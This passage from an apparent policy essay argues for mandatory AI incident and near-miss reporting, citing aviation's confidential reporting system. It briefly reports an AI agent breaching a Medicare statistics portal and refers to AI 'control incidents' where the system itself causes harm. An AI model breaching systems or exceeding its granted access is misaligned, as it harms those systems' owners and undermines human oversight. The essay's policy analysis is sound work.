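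In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem, while in an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a computer or its data is the target. The visa applications fit the first description, but the hospital attack fits the second because a person carried it out. Even this broader guidance would therefore cover only part of a typical cascade.

Near misses are valuable because they are far more common than disasters. If one leak in 200 leads to an attack, a regulator that hears about every leak, not just the attacks, will have 200 cases to study instead of one and can look for what the harmless leaks had in common.

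However, companies have good reasons to hesitate. A candid report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer notes that this could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. It would also be useful to an attacker if the agency holding the report were breached. California partly addresses this by exempting incident reports from its public records law.

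Slow reporting also has drawbacks. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that one of the company's agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then sent the message to a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. A short first notice followed by a fuller report, as under the EU's Code, would meet the needs for speed and completeness reasonably well.

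American aviation encourages pilots to report their mistakes. They send the reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar system for AI could protect companies that promptly report near misses but leave them fully liable once somebody is hurt. Removing names would conceal companies less effectively than pilots, because only a handful of companies build the most powerful models.
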